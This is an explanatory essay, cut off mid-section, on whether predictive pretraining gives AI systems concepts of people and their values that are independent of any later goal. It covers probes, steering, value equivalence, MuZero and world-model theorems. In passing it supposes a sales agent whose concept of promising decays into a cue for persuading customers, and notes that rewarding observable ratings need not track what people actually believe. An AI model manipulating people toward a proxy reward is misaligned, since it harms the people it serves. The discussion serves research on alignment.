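# Whether self-supervised predictive pretraining gives AI goal-independent representations of human concepts

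## What a goal-independent representation would be

A language model is a computer program that, given some text, assigns a probability to everything that might come next. Developers build one by training a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights, on web pages, books, code and other writing. For most of that training, the network's only task is prediction. Yet the trained models can sort film reviews, answer medical questions and explain why a character in a story is angry. Some AI safety researchers therefore suspect that predictive training produces general internal concepts of people, and of what people care about, that are not shaped by any particular goal.

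An agent trained from the start to earn one reward may come to represent only what bears on that reward. If predictive training avoids this narrowing, developers could choose a system's goal later, and the system would already have the concepts that the goal refers to. How plausible this is depends a good deal on what "goal-independent" means, and the term has at least four meanings.

### Predicting the next token

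Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a standard textbook, describes how these models are trained. At each position in a text, the model receives the correct preceding tokens and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. This training is called self-supervised because the text itself supplies the correct next token, so nobody has to label the data.

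The loss is the number that training tries to make small. At each position it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true next token:

$$\text{loss} = -\log p(\text{true next token} \mid \text{preceding tokens})$$

The loss is zero if the model gives the true token a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. An algorithm called gradient descent then shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the average loss, and repeats this over a corpus that can run to trillions of tokens.

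Take the sentence "She kept her promise", treat each word as one token, and give the model the first word for free. With invented probabilities and natural logarithms, the scoring goes like this:

| True next word | Probability the model gave it | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| kept | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| her | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| promise | 0.10 | 2.30 |

The total loss is 8.52 and the average is 2.84. For comparison, *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) calculates that a model that assigned equal probability to every token in a 32,000-token vocabulary would have a loss of 10.37 on each token.

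The preceding sentence might be "Ana had told her brother she would come to the hospital." Without that sentence, a model has to assign probability to "distance", "job" and "coat" after "She kept her". With it, a model whose internal state registers that Ana has committed to doing something might raise the probability of "promise" from 0.10 to 0.40, which would reduce its loss on that word from 2.30 to 0.92. The reduction is small, but similar passages occur many times, and training on each one pushes the weights towards whatever internal arrangement produces the reduction.

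### Representations, probes and steering

Between the incoming text and the outgoing probabilities, the network computes a series of intermediate states, layer by layer, each of them a long list of numbers. In the broad usage of machine learning, a representation is the internal numerical state by which a model distinguishes one input from another. Wang (2026), in *Learning Representations through Token Prediction*, writes the last step of the computation compactly. If Θ(X) is the list of numbers computed for a context X, and E<sub>v</sub> is a list of the same length stored for token v, then

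$$p(v \mid X) \propto \exp\left(E_v \cdot \Theta(X)\right)$$

The earlier text affects the prediction only through Θ(X), so two contexts with the same Θ lead to the same predictions.

Philosophers tend to want more than this before they speak of representation, since on the broad usage almost any state between input and output qualifies. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, proposes four conditions that are together sufficient. An internal state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, if the system can exploit that information, if exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and if the state plays a part in the mechanism that produces this behaviour. "Information" here is mutual information, the amount by which learning one quantity reduces the average surprise at another:

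$$I(X,Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y)$$

The entropy, H, is the average of the same negative logarithm used as the training loss. Yetman gives the example of a map of Toronto, which carries information about both the streets and the ink available at the printing works. A person finding her way uses only the information about the streets, so for her the map represents the streets and not the ink.

Researchers test for the first two of these conditions with a linear probe, which Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. Suppose the feature is whether a speaker has made a promise. The researcher runs many passages through the model, records its internal state on each, labels each passage by hand, and trains a classifier to predict the label from the state alone. The classifier compares a weighted sum of the state's numbers with a threshold,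 and the model's own weights stay fixed. If the probe does well on passages it has not seen, the state carries information about promising.

The probe is deliberately simple because a powerful classifier might work out something from the state that the rest of the model could never extract, whereas the model's later layers can presumably read anything a weighted sum can. But a probe's failure is poor evidence that the information is missing, as Yetman points out, because a different probe might have found it.

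A probe's success can also be misleading. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) describes a probe trained to find grammatical categories that works by identifying the word and getting the category from that. A probe for promises could likewise rely on words such as "swear" and "vow". One safeguard is a control task, in which the researcher gives word types random labels and checks how well the probe predicts them. A probe that scores highly on this task is memorising words. A deeper limit, which *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) sets out alongside the control task, is that the model may not use a feature to make predictions even if a probe can read it.

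To find out whether it does, researchers intervene. In steering, they add a chosen direction v to the model's internal state h with some strength α, which *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) writes as

$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha v$$

and watch whether the output changes. A common recipe for v, described in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), is to average the states for examples that show the behaviour and subtract the average for examples that do not. Imagine adding a "promise" direction while the model processes a mere forecast ("I'll probably be there at six"). If the model now gives more probability to a reproach when the speaker fails to turn up, then that state was doing some of the work.

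Steering evidence can also mislead. Steering a state may fail to change the output only because a second state carries the same information, or it may change the output by disturbing another feature encoded in the same activations. The effects also vary greatly between behaviours. Still, when a probe and an intervention give consistent results, together they are much stronger evidence than either alone.

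### Base models and what comes after them

Pretraining, the long first phase of training, produces a base model, which continues text. Given an exam question, it may well produce another one, because exam papers usually contain several questions in a row. Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. Jurafsky and Martin describe two stages. Developers first continue the next-token training on instructions paired with good responses. They then take pairs of responses in which people have marked one as better, and use reinforcement learning or a similar method to train the model to produce the preferred kind. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where the reward depends on whether a mathematical answer or a piece of code is correct.

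Pretraining and post-training are no longer clearly separate. Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026), in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, write that the most capable models now go through a midtraining stage between the two. Their own recipe at NVIDIA uses hundreds of billions of tokens of software-engineering data, with a small share of records of AI agents at work, and they say it is meant to prepare the model for later training as an agent. *Position* (2025), a paper on how to evaluate base models, counts midtraining as part of pretraining. By that definition, a good part of a "base model's" training may have been on text chosen for a later use.

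### Four senses of goal-independence

A representation is goal-independent in the origin sense if it formed without the downstream objective, meaning the task someone later uses it for. Whether it qualifies depends on the task. A model from NVIDIA's recipe might have a concept of promising that formed without any influence from contract review, but a concept of a software bug that was strongly shaped by its developers' plan to build a coding agent. Developers' aims also enter ordinary pretraining through the choice of data, even when they are absent from the loss. Developers filter the text, often with classifiers that favour material resembling Wikipedia or books.

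In the coverage sense, a representation is goal-independent if it contains the information any later goal would need. Taken literally, this is nearly impossible. If a model gives two different inputs the same internal state, there is always some possible goal that requires treating them differently, and no later training on top of that state can recover the difference. Only a representation that discards nothing would serve every conceivable goal, and the raw text already does this without making the information easier to use. A claim of coverage is therefore useful only if it specifies a family of goals, and it should also require that a method as simple as a linear probe can extract the information.

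Convergence means that systems trained on different objectives learn the same representation. Even a single objective does not fix a representation's numbers, so "the same" cannot require identical numbers. In Wang's formula, multiplying every Θ(X) by an invertible matrix A and every E<sub>v</sub> by the inverse transpose of A changes the internal numbers but leaves each product E<sub>v</sub> · Θ(X), and therefore every prediction and loss, unchanged. Wang accordingly describes token prediction as picking out a class of equivalent representations. Such a change of coordinates preserves what a linear probe can read but may alter distances between concepts, so anyone who claims convergence has to specify which properties should match.

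Finally, a representation is goal-independent in the persistence sense if it stays intact when the model is later trained to pursue a goal. Persistence could fail because the training changes the internal state, or because the model comes to use a largely unchanged state differently. The subtitle of *Represented but misread* (2026) describes the second possibility, that post-training alters how models read out what they represent. A probe that works equally well before and after post-training would not detect this second change.

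The concept "promise" shows that a representation can be goal-independent in origin but still lack coverage. A person who makes a promise takes on an obligation to the listener, who may complain if she breaks it and may also release her from it. Suppose a base model has learned from novels and letters to tell a promise from a forecast, and a company then turns it into a sales agent. The concept is independent of selling in the origin sense, because nobody had sales in mind when it formed. But it may not cover what a legal adviser needs to know, which includes whether the listener released the speaker. If that matters in little of the training text, the model may fail to distinguish released promises from unreleased ones.

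Convergence could also fail if a trading agent trained from scratch on profit grouped promises with threats, because both are evidence of what the other party will do next. If the two systems instead agreed on a crude concept that ignores release from promises, they would converge, but with poor coverage. Once the company starts rewarding closed sales, the concept might decay into a cue for phrases that win over customers. Persistence would then fail, though the history of the pretrained concept would be unchanged.

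None of the four senses means independence from every objective, because prediction is itself an objective. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) gives the exact solution for a model flexible enough to compute any function. Such a model minimises the average loss by matching, for each context, the frequencies with which each token follows it in the training data. Representing a distinction therefore lowers the loss only to the extent that the distinction changes those frequencies, and lowers it more when the contexts involved are common. This biases what the model learns, and the open question is how well the resulting representations serve goals chosen later.

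### People, what they value, and what a system values

"Representing human concepts" covers several things that are easily confused. A model may represent a person, including that Ana has a brother, that she believes he is ill, and that he will be hurt if she stays away. It may also represent what people value, for instance that they generally think it wrong to break a promise, but that most would excuse Ana for breaking one if she had stopped to help at a road accident. Both differ from the system itself valuing promises, which would mean that its choice of actions depends on promises being kept, and not merely on people wanting them kept. A base model continuing a swindler's letter can use a detailed concept of promising to write a promise that the swindler does not intend to keep.

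Yetman draws a related distinction in a footnote between representations that are supposed to fit the world, like beliefs, and representations that the world is supposed to fit, like desires. The four conditions above concern only the belief-like kind. Similarly, a successful steering experiment can show that a model uses its concept of promising to predict text, but not that the model cares about promises.

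The phrase "human values" is also ambiguous. It can mean ordinary human judgement, roughly what people say when asked what matters to them or which of two outcomes is better. Barnett (2023) uses this standard in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, an essay on what the language model GPT-4 implies for older arguments about AI risk. The phrase can also mean an idealised version of human values, which is what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. The best-known account of this is "coherent extrapolated volition", from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Barnett treats it as an aspiration, not as the minimum for avoiding catastrophe.

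People's ordinary moral judgements can differ sharply from the idealised judgements they would reach after enough reflection. Many people in a slaveholding society would have said that a promise to return a runaway was binding, and one hopes that enough reflection would have changed their minds. A model trained on that society's writing could learn to predict the ordinary judgement very well, but it would have few examples of the idealised one to learn from, because most of the reflection had not yet happened. Evidence that a model matches survey answers or everyday moral verdicts therefore bears directly on whether it represents values in the ordinary sense, but only weakly on whether it represents them in the idealised sense.

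Predictive pretraining raises two questions. The first, which is empirical, is whether base models represent people and what people value, and in which of the four senses these representations are independent of later goals. The second is what follows if they do, in particular whether it becomes much easier to build systems that act as people would want. Answering yes to the first would not settle the second, because a system might represent human values accurately and still choose its actions on other grounds.

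## How a single goal narrows what an agent represents

An animal, robot or program with a single goal can ignore most of its surroundings. In *A Stroll Through the Worlds of Animals and Men*, the biologist Jakob von Uexküll (1934) used *Umwelt* to mean the world as it exists for one kind of animal, made up of what the animal perceives and does. His best-known example is the female tick, which is blind and deaf. After mating, she climbs to the tip of a twig, guided by her skin's sensitivity to light, and waits. The smell of butyric acid, which all mammals give off, makes her drop. If she lands on something warm, she finds a hairless spot and drinks; on something cold, she climbs back up.

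When experimenters put other fluids behind artificial membranes, ticks drank any fluid at the right temperature. This does little harm to a tick in a meadow, because warm fluid behind a skin is nearly always blood there. In the laboratory, the difference between blood and other fluids matters, but the tick cannot detect it.

In another translation of the same book, *A Foray into the Worlds of Animals and Humans* (1934), von Uexküll compares the tick to a gourmet who picks only the raisins out of a cake. An animal's environment, he writes, is "only a piece cut out of its surroundings". He rejected Darwinian biology and did not attribute this narrowing to natural selection. Later writers did, including Charlie Steiner, who explains the term in *The AI is the model* (2019) by saying that organisms evolve to model only what they need to survive and reproduce.

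Steiner applies the term Umwelt to the person an AI is modelling, rather than to the AI itself. An AI's best predictive model might be written in terms of atoms, and nothing in such a model corresponds to "Charlie wants to go to the gym". To represent that desire, the AI needs concepts of Charlie, going and gyms, which are all parts of Charlie's world. So a system that represents what people value has to divide up the world roughly as people do. If its own goal leads it to represent only a few cues, as the tick does, it may well lack the concept of a gym.

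### States that come from a goal

Reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by reward, normally begins with a list of the states the environment can be in. The designer then adds a reward that makes some of them better than others. Amir, Niv and Langdon (2023), in *States as goal-directed concepts*, propose to reverse the order. They start from the agent's experiences, which are sequences of observations and actions, and define a goal g as a preference between probability distributions over experiences. Two distributions are equivalent if the goal ranks neither above the other. The agent's states are then the groups of equivalent distributions:

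$$S_g = \Delta(H)/\sim_g$$

Here Δ(H) is the set of all probability distributions over finite experiences, and dividing by ∼<sub>g</sub> means grouping together those that are equally good under the goal.

Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025), in *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, illustrate this with a walk to the park. Someone who only wants to get there can treat every route as the same. If she also wants coffee from her favourite café, she has to distinguish routes that pass it from those that don't. They call these groups of routes "telic states", from the Greek for "purpose", and trace the idea to Dharmakīrti, a Buddhist philosopher of about the seventh century. He held that we count different objects as cups because they serve the same purpose, such as drinking, not because of any intrinsic similarity.

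The empirical support so far is thin. In the 2023 paper, Amir and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which rats sniffed an odour and then poked their noses into a left or right well for sugar water. One well delivered it sooner, or delivered more, and this changed between blocks of trials. The researchers assumed a goal with three weights, for larger amounts, shorter delays and the right-hand side, and fitted the weights to each rat's behaviour. The fitted weights for amount and delay were significantly larger than those for simulated animals that chose at random, but the weight for side was not. This shows that the rats wanted more sugar sooner, but not that their brains treated equally good experiences as the same, because the researchers computed the states from the fitted goal rather than looking for them in the animals.

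Amir and colleagues also assume that the agent already has a fixed model of its environment, which it needs in order to judge what experiences a way of behaving will produce. They do not address how it acquired that model. Their theory therefore describes how a goal might group experiences for an agent that can already predict them, but it leaves open what the predictive model itself has to contain.

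### Value equivalence

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, answer that question exactly for one kind of planning. In their setting, an agent in state s takes an action a, receives a reward r(s, a) and moves to a new state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a). A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. A value function v assigns each state a number, typically an estimate of future rewards, and a discount factor γ < 1 makes later rewards count for less.

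Agents often plan by starting with a rough value function and improving it. The improvement step is the Bellman operator:

$$\mathcal{T}_\pi[v](s) = \mathbb{E}_{A \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s),\; S' \sim p(\cdot \mid s,A)}\left[r(s,A) + \gamma\, v(S')\right]$$

Each update sets the value of a state to the average reward for the next action, plus the discounted value of the state that action leads to. Repeating the update from any starting guess converges on the true value of following the policy.

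A model, in this setting, is a pair (r, p), the agent's account of rewards and transitions. By Definition 1 of the paper, two models m and m̃ are value equivalent with respect to a set of policies Π and a set of functions 𝒱 if and only if

$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v = \tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi v \quad \text{for all } \pi \in \Pi \text{ and all } v \in \mathcal{V}$$

The two models may disagree about anything that makes no difference to these updates.

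Write ℳ(Π, 𝒱) for the set of candidate models that are value equivalent to the true one. Property 3 in the paper is that this set can only shrink as the demands on the model grow:

$$\Pi' \subseteq \Pi,\; \mathcal{V}' \subseteq \mathcal{V} \;\Rightarrow\; \mathcal{M}(\Pi,\mathcal{V}) \subseteq \mathcal{M}(\Pi',\mathcal{V}')$$

Property 2 covers the extreme case, in which the model has to give correct updates for every policy and every function. Then only the perfect model is left, or no model is left if the candidates never included the perfect one. So how much an agent can safely get wrong depends on how varied its uses for the model are.

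### A robot that has no use for people

A hypothetical delivery robot has a battery that is either charged or low, and a person either is or isn't in its path, so its world has four states. The robot can either drive on or dock. The floor has charging strips, so either action can leave the battery charged or low. The robot earns a reward of 1 for driving while charged and nothing otherwise. It is heavy enough that a person in its way doesn't slow it down.

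Let the current value function be 10 for charged states and 2 for low ones, with γ = 0.9. If the robot drives on while charged, it stays charged with probability 0.7, and a person in the path is still there afterwards with probability 0.8. From the state "charged, person in path", the true model gives

$$1 + 0.9\,(0.56 \times 10 + 0.14 \times 10 + 0.24 \times 2 + 0.06 \times 2) = 7.84$$

where the four terms stand for charged with a person, charged with a clear path, low with a person, and low with a clear path. Now take a crude model in which the path is always clear. It gives 1 + 0.9 (0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2), which is also 7.84.

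If the planner starts with a value of zero everywhere and looks for the best action at each step, every later value function depends only on charge, because neither the rewards nor the battery depends on the person. A model that merges the two person states therefore leads to the same choices as the perfect one throughout planning.

Suppose the owners subtract 5 from the value of any state with a person in the path, to make the robot avoid people. The true model's update falls to 4.24, while the crude model still gives 7.84. More planning with the crude model will not correct this, because the 3.6 difference depends on a probability that the crude model gets wrong.

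Grimm and colleagues also give a bound on how much a set of uses leaves undetermined. For a known reward, a transition model has (|S| − 1)|S||A| free numbers, which for the robot is 3 × 4 × 2 = 24. Their Proposition 2 concerns m policies and k functions that are independent, meaning roughly that none is a weighted combination of the others. The remaining number of dimensions is then at most

$$|S|\,(|S||A| - mk)$$

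Two policies, "always drive" and "always dock", are enough to stand for every policy the robot could follow, so m = 2. A single function (k = 1) gives a bound of 24, which is no restriction. After that the bound falls quickly:

| Functions for which the updates must be right | k | Bound | What can still be wrong, for each state and action |
|---|---|---|---|
| All functions of charge alone | 2 | 16 | The chance of a person in the path, both when the battery ends up charged and when it ends up low |
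| Also one function of whether a person is there | 3 | 8 | How often the two conditions occur together |
| Also one function of the combination | 4 | 0 | Nothing |

In the first row, two of the three free numbers for each state and action are about people, and the robot can get all sixteen of these wrong without doing worse at its goal. The table also shows that adding goals does not always help, because a second goal whose values depend only on charge, such as returning to base with a full battery, requires nothing beyond what the first already required.

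The robot can ignore people here because the example assumes they don't slow it down. If a person could block the way to the charger, merging the person states would produce bad plans, and the robot would need to represent people, at least as obstacles. A sales agent has to represent much more about its customers, because their beliefs and moods affect whether they buy. A single goal therefore has the strongest narrowing effect when people don't affect whether the agent achieves it. When they do, the agent needs to represent whatever helps it predict the outcome it is rewarded for, which may leave out most of what matters to the people themselves.

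Value equivalence also establishes only what an agent may leave out. The perfect model is always value equivalent to itself, so an agent with one goal and memory to spare could represent people anyway. Grimm and colleagues expect narrowing to help because real agents have limited capacity. Their Proposition 3 shows that a model fitted by maximum likelihood, which is also the principle behind next-token prediction, may fail to be value equivalent even when the same class of models contains one that is. Prediction without a reward therefore drops features too, though different ones. Suppose the robot's model has room for one yes-or-no fact. If people pass on a regular timetable and the battery is harder to predict, maximum likelihood may use that room for the people, and the robot will run out of power.

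### What MuZero learned from reward

MuZero, a game-playing system that DeepMind introduced around 2020, is the best-known example of a model trained in this spirit. It reached superhuman play in Go, chess and shogi. Its network turns the current situation into an internal state, and a second component predicts the next internal state and the reward for a given action. At each simulated step, training compares the predicted reward, position value and policy with targets. The policy target comes from the system's own search through possible moves. The loss doesn't require the internal state to predict the next screen or board. Grimm and colleagues count MuZero among the successes that their principle helps explain.

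He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, tested how far such a model could be trusted. They trained 30 agents from different random starting points for Cart Pole, in which the player balances a pole on a moving cart, and for Lunar Lander, and 20 for the Atari game Breakout. Training ran for 100,000, one million and 500,000 steps respectively. They then asked how well each agent's model could evaluate a policy π over the next h steps, measuring

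$$\left|v_h^{\pi}(s) - \hat{v}_h^{\pi}(s)\right|$$

which is the gap between the discounted rewards that the policy would really collect from state s and those the model predicts.

MuZero's learned models were generally not accurate enough to evaluate policies, and they became less accurate the more a policy differed from those that had collected the training data. This limits how much MuZero can improve by planning, because a better policy usually differs from the earlier ones. The errors matter less in ordinary play, because the search favours moves to which the learned policy already gives high probability, and the model is more accurate for those moves. Agents that planned scored substantially higher than their policy networks did alone, although their separately learned value estimates may account for part of the gain.

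Under Definition 1, this is a failure over Π, the set of policies. The reward never changed, so the experiment doesn't test how MuZero's model handles a new goal. It also doesn't show that the reward-based loss caused the failure. He and colleagues expected the failure because the model had learned only from data that earlier policies collected. A model trained to predict every pixel of the same games would also have seen little data on moves those policies rarely made. An experiment could separate the two causes by training otherwise identical agents with and without an added loss for reconstructing observations, then changing the reward and comparing them. One argument against adding such a loss is that predicting whole images uses much of a network's capacity on details irrelevant to the task, but a later goal may depend on details that don't matter in Breakout.

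### What competence at many goals requires

A single goal can let an agent ignore most of the world. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that, under certain assumptions, having many goals forces an agent to learn about the rest.

The proof assumes an environment with finitely many states and at least two actions, where every state can be reached from every other and the transition probabilities don't change over time. The agent sees the full state and chooses its actions without randomness. Each goal consists of one sequence of sub-goals or several alternative sequences, any of which the agent can complete to succeed. A sub-goal might be to reach a given state eventually or in the next step. A goal's depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. The agent counts as competent up to depth n, with failure rate δ, if its chance of achieving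 every goal of depth n or less is at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance for that goal. The proof assumes nothing about the agent's training or internal structure.

Given such an agent, with n > 1, anyone who can query its policy can work out an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P, with an error of at most

$$\left|\hat{P}_{ss'}(a) - P_{ss'}(a)\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P_{ss'}(a)\left(1-P_{ss'}(a)\right)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

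The method offers the agent bets. Suppose we want to know the probability, in fact 0.56, that the delivery robot will still be charged and the person still in its path after it drives on from that same state. We give a competent agent a goal that it can meet in either of two ways. Both require it to return to the state and drive on 100 times. The first succeeds if the outcome occurs at most r times, and the second if it occurs more than r times. The agent has to choose one at the start, and its first action shows which it chose.

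When r is small, a perfect agent chooses "more than r". As we raise r, it switches to "at most r" when r reaches the median number of occurrences, which here is 56. Dividing this by 100 gives the probability. An imperfect agent may switch a little early or late, so its choices only narrow the probability to a range. With δ = 0.1 and a true probability of 0.56, the error is at most about 0.23 for goals of depth 11 and about 0.07 for depth 101.

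This result depends on long horizons. Richens and colleagues prove separately that an agent can be perfect at every goal it must achieve in the next step and still reveal nothing about the transition probabilities. Such an agent only needs to know which action is most likely to work, not how likely.

A further experiment tested a simplified version of the extraction in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, retraining the agents ten times on different data. At every depth tested, the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The recovered models still had a low average error, which fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. So in a small environment, the extraction seems to need only good average performance, a more realistic condition than competence at every goal.

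The theorem is consistent with value equivalence. The bets that reveal a transition are goals about the states involved, so bets about people are goals in which people matter. An agent that excels only at long sequences of goals about its battery has to encode how the battery behaves, but in the robot's world it could still merge the person states, as the crude model did. An agent is forced to build a wider model when its goals are broader, not merely more difficult.

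Even a broadly competent agent can fail to represent rare events. If an outcome has a probability of 0.001, then with δ = 0.1 and depth 101 the bound allows an error of about 0.0047, nearly five times that probability. An agent could therefore treat the event as impossible and still meet the standard. For example, a robot might perform well on every goal in the set without representing the fact that one person in a thousand stumbles when it passes.

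### Whether the theorem reaches concepts of people

Real agents don't see the full state of the world, least of all when the state includes what someone believes, and many of them act partly at random. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes both restrictions. A randomising agent must have a failure rate below one half, because an agent that tossed a coin over every bet would reach exactly half the best possible chance in the worst case, and its choices would reveal nothing. With n trials, which need goals of depth 2n + 1, the error is at most

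$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{n}L} + \frac{2L}{3n} + \frac{1}{n}, \qquad L = \log\frac{2(1-\delta)}{1-2\delta}$$

For the robot's probability of 0.56, with δ = 0.1 and 100 trials, this is about 0.08. Cifuentes also shows that simpler bets are enough for agents that do not randomise. The agent chooses between seeing an outcome r times in a row and missing it s times in a row, so each goal has only two alternatives instead of the very large number the original proof needed.

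The same error bound holds when the agent sees only partial observations, and even when every state looks the same to it. Cifuentes calls this counterintuitive. It holds because the best policy for these bets is to choose the first action well and then wander at random, which will eventually produce the required number of trials. The agent needs the right probability only for its first action, and it may achieve the goal without ever finding out that it has. He adds that the result might fail if the agent also had to be quick, since wandering would no longer be a good policy.

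For concepts of people, the wording of the goals matters more. In Cifuentes's proof, the goals refer to the real, hidden states. He points out that if they refer to observations instead, an agent can be optimal without knowing the underlying world. Suppose an assistant is talking to Ana, from the earlier example, who is worried about her brother. If the assistant is nearly optimal at a wide range of long goals that include Ana actually believing he is safe, and her beliefs are among the states of a suitable finite model, then its policy must encode how those beliefs change. If the goals are only that Ana types "thanks, that helps" or gives five stars, the proof no longer guarantees this. Goals of this second kind are more common, because developers can usually reward only what they can observe.

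Even in the favourable case, the theorem establishes less than people usually mean by a concept. The person applying it supplies the list of states. If "person in the path" is on the list, the theorem covers transitions to and from that state, but if the list consists of pixel patterns, it covers transitions between those patterns and doesn't imply that the agent groups any of them together as people. Richens and colleagues state explicitly that they show that the policy encodes a model, but not that the agent uses it for planning, and that they don't establish anything about what the agent knows. Recovering the model takes a long series of carefully designed goals, so the theorem gives no reason to expect that a linear probe could read the same information from the agent's internal state.

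Transition probabilities may also fail to determine what causes what. Richens and colleagues give the example of two variables present at the same moment, where almost any set of transition probabilities for the pair is compatible with either one causing the other. An agent could predict perfectly that Ana's smile and her relief come and go together and still have no basis for deciding which causes the other. Someone who wanted to help Ana, not just make her smile, would need to know.

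The theorem is therefore good evidence against the view that training for reward always produces something like the tick. An agent rewarded for a wide enough range of long tasks has to learn how its world works, including how people behave wherever the tasks depend on it. But the range has to include goals about the hidden facts of people's lives, and such goals are hard to specify and even harder to reward. A model can learn about those facts without such goals by predicting what people write about them.

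## Why predicting text preserves information no task has asked for

Next-token training penalises a model for treating two contexts alike when different words tend to follow them, whether or not anyone has a use for the difference. Suppose many passages end with "He cried out in", and the next word is always "pain" or "joy". In half of them, a doctor has just pressed on the man's broken wrist, and the next word is "pain" 90% of the time. In the other half, his daughter has just walked off a plane, and it is "pain" 10% of the time.

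A model with a different internal state for each context can give the right probabilities in both. Its average loss is then

$$-0.9 \ln 0.9 - 0.1 \ln 0.1 = 0.325 \text{ nats}$$

where a nat is the unit of loss for natural logarithms. No predictor can do better from these contexts, because the next word really is uncertain. A model with the same state for both contexts has to make the same prediction in both. Its best choice is 0.5, which costs −ln 0.5 = 0.693 nats. Merging the contexts therefore costs an extra 0.368 nats each time one of them comes up, and no later computation on the merged state can recover it.

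The cost depends on how far apart the two predictions should be. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(p‖q), is the average extra loss from predicting q when the true probabilities are p. If two equally common contexts have next-token distributions p₁ and p₂, with average m, merging them costs

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(p_1 \,\|\, m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(p_2 \,\|\, m)$$

which is zero only if p₁ and p₂ are the same. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 for "pain", the cost would be just 0.010 nats.

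The benefit of separating two contexts also depends on how often they occur. If the two together account for one token in a million, separating them lowers the average loss by 0.000000368 nats, or about 368,000 nats in total over a corpus of a trillion tokens. A change that improved every prediction by 0.001 nats would lower the total loss by a billion nats. A model with limited capacity may do better to make that change and leave the two contexts merged. Training therefore pushes the model to separate such contexts, as the merging argument implies, but the push can be very weak.

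### Predictive sufficiency

A representation that makes no costly merges is "predictively sufficient". Chedid (2026), in *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention*, defines this for a summary S<sub>t</sub> of the tokens X₁, …, X<sub>t</sub> by the condition

$$P(X_{t+1} \mid X_{1:t}) = P(X_{t+1} \mid S_t)$$

in every context that can occur. Someone who has the summary would gain nothing, for predicting the next token, by going back to the text.

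Chedid's example amounts to choosing one of two biased coins at random and tossing it repeatedly. The first coin lands heads with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.2. After two heads and a tail, the first coin is four times as likely as the second to be in use, so the probability that it is in use is 0.8. The next toss will then be heads with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Any sequence with one more head than tails gives the same answer, whatever its length or order. The number of heads minus the number of tails, s, is therefore a sufficient summary of the past tosses for predicting the next one.

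This summary discards most of the history, but it still determines the probability that the first coin is in use, which is 4<sup>s</sup>/(1 + 4<sup>s</sup>). The predictor only had to predict the next toss, but it ends up with information about the coin because the coin affects the tosses.

Sufficiency does not require a model to be able to reconstruct the text, or to store each fact separately, or to store anything in a form that a linear probe could read. It doesn't even guarantee good predictions. Chedid uses an existing formula to split the average excess loss into two parts:

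$$\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{KL}(p^* \| \hat{p})\right] = I(X_{t+1}; X_{1:t} \mid S_t) + \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{KL}(p^S \| \hat{p})\right]$$

Here p* is the true next-token distribution given the full context, p<sup>S</sup> is the best prediction anyone could make from the summary, and p̂ is the model's actual prediction. The first part is the loss due to information missing from the representation, which is zero exactly when the representation is sufficient. The second is the error of the prediction head, the last step of the network, which turns the representation into probabilities. In the "pain" example, merging the contexts makes the first part 0.368. If the head then predicts 0.6 where it should predict 0.5, the second part is 0.020. A better head could remove the 0.020 but not the 0.368.

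A predictor can ignore some things, just as the delivery robot could ignore people. But an ideal predictor can treat two contexts as the same only if the difference between them doesn't affect which words are likely to follow. People write about many things besides battery charge, so predicting their text requires information about those things too.

### Information that matters only later

The definition above concerns a single prediction, but a model reading a long text makes a prediction at every position. A promise on page 10 of a novel may not affect the next word but still affect what the characters say on page 200.

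*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) studies a small process called Random–Random–XOR. It repeatedly produces two random bits, then a third that is 1 exactly when the first two differ. The first bit doesn't help predict the second, but a predictor that has forgotten the first can only guess the third.

A recurrent network with the lowest possible next-token loss must retain everything in the past that helps to predict the entire future. This general result follows from a 2001 paper by Cosma Shalizi and James Crutchfield, cited by Shai and colleagues, on computational mechanics, a theory of what optimal prediction requires. A recurrent network reads a text once, carrying a running summary forward, so it can't recover anything it drops from that summary.

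Most language models are transformers, which can look back at earlier tokens at each prediction. A transformer could therefore, in principle, wait to process the first bit until it needed it. For this reason, Shai and colleagues call the implication for transformers "much less obvious" and treat it as a hypothesis to test. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025), a follow-up, makes the stronger claim that Shai and colleagues showed that transformers minimising next-token loss must represent the distribution over the whole future, but the support for this in transformers is mainly experimental.

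### Belief states in trained transformers

The experiments use hidden Markov models, which are simple machines for producing sequences. The machine is always in one of a few hidden states. At each step it emits a token and moves to a state, possibly the same one, with fixed probabilities. An observer who knows these probabilities but sees only the tokens can work out how likely each hidden state is. This list of probabilities is the observer's belief state, η. After a new token x, Bayes' rule changes it to

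$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}}$$

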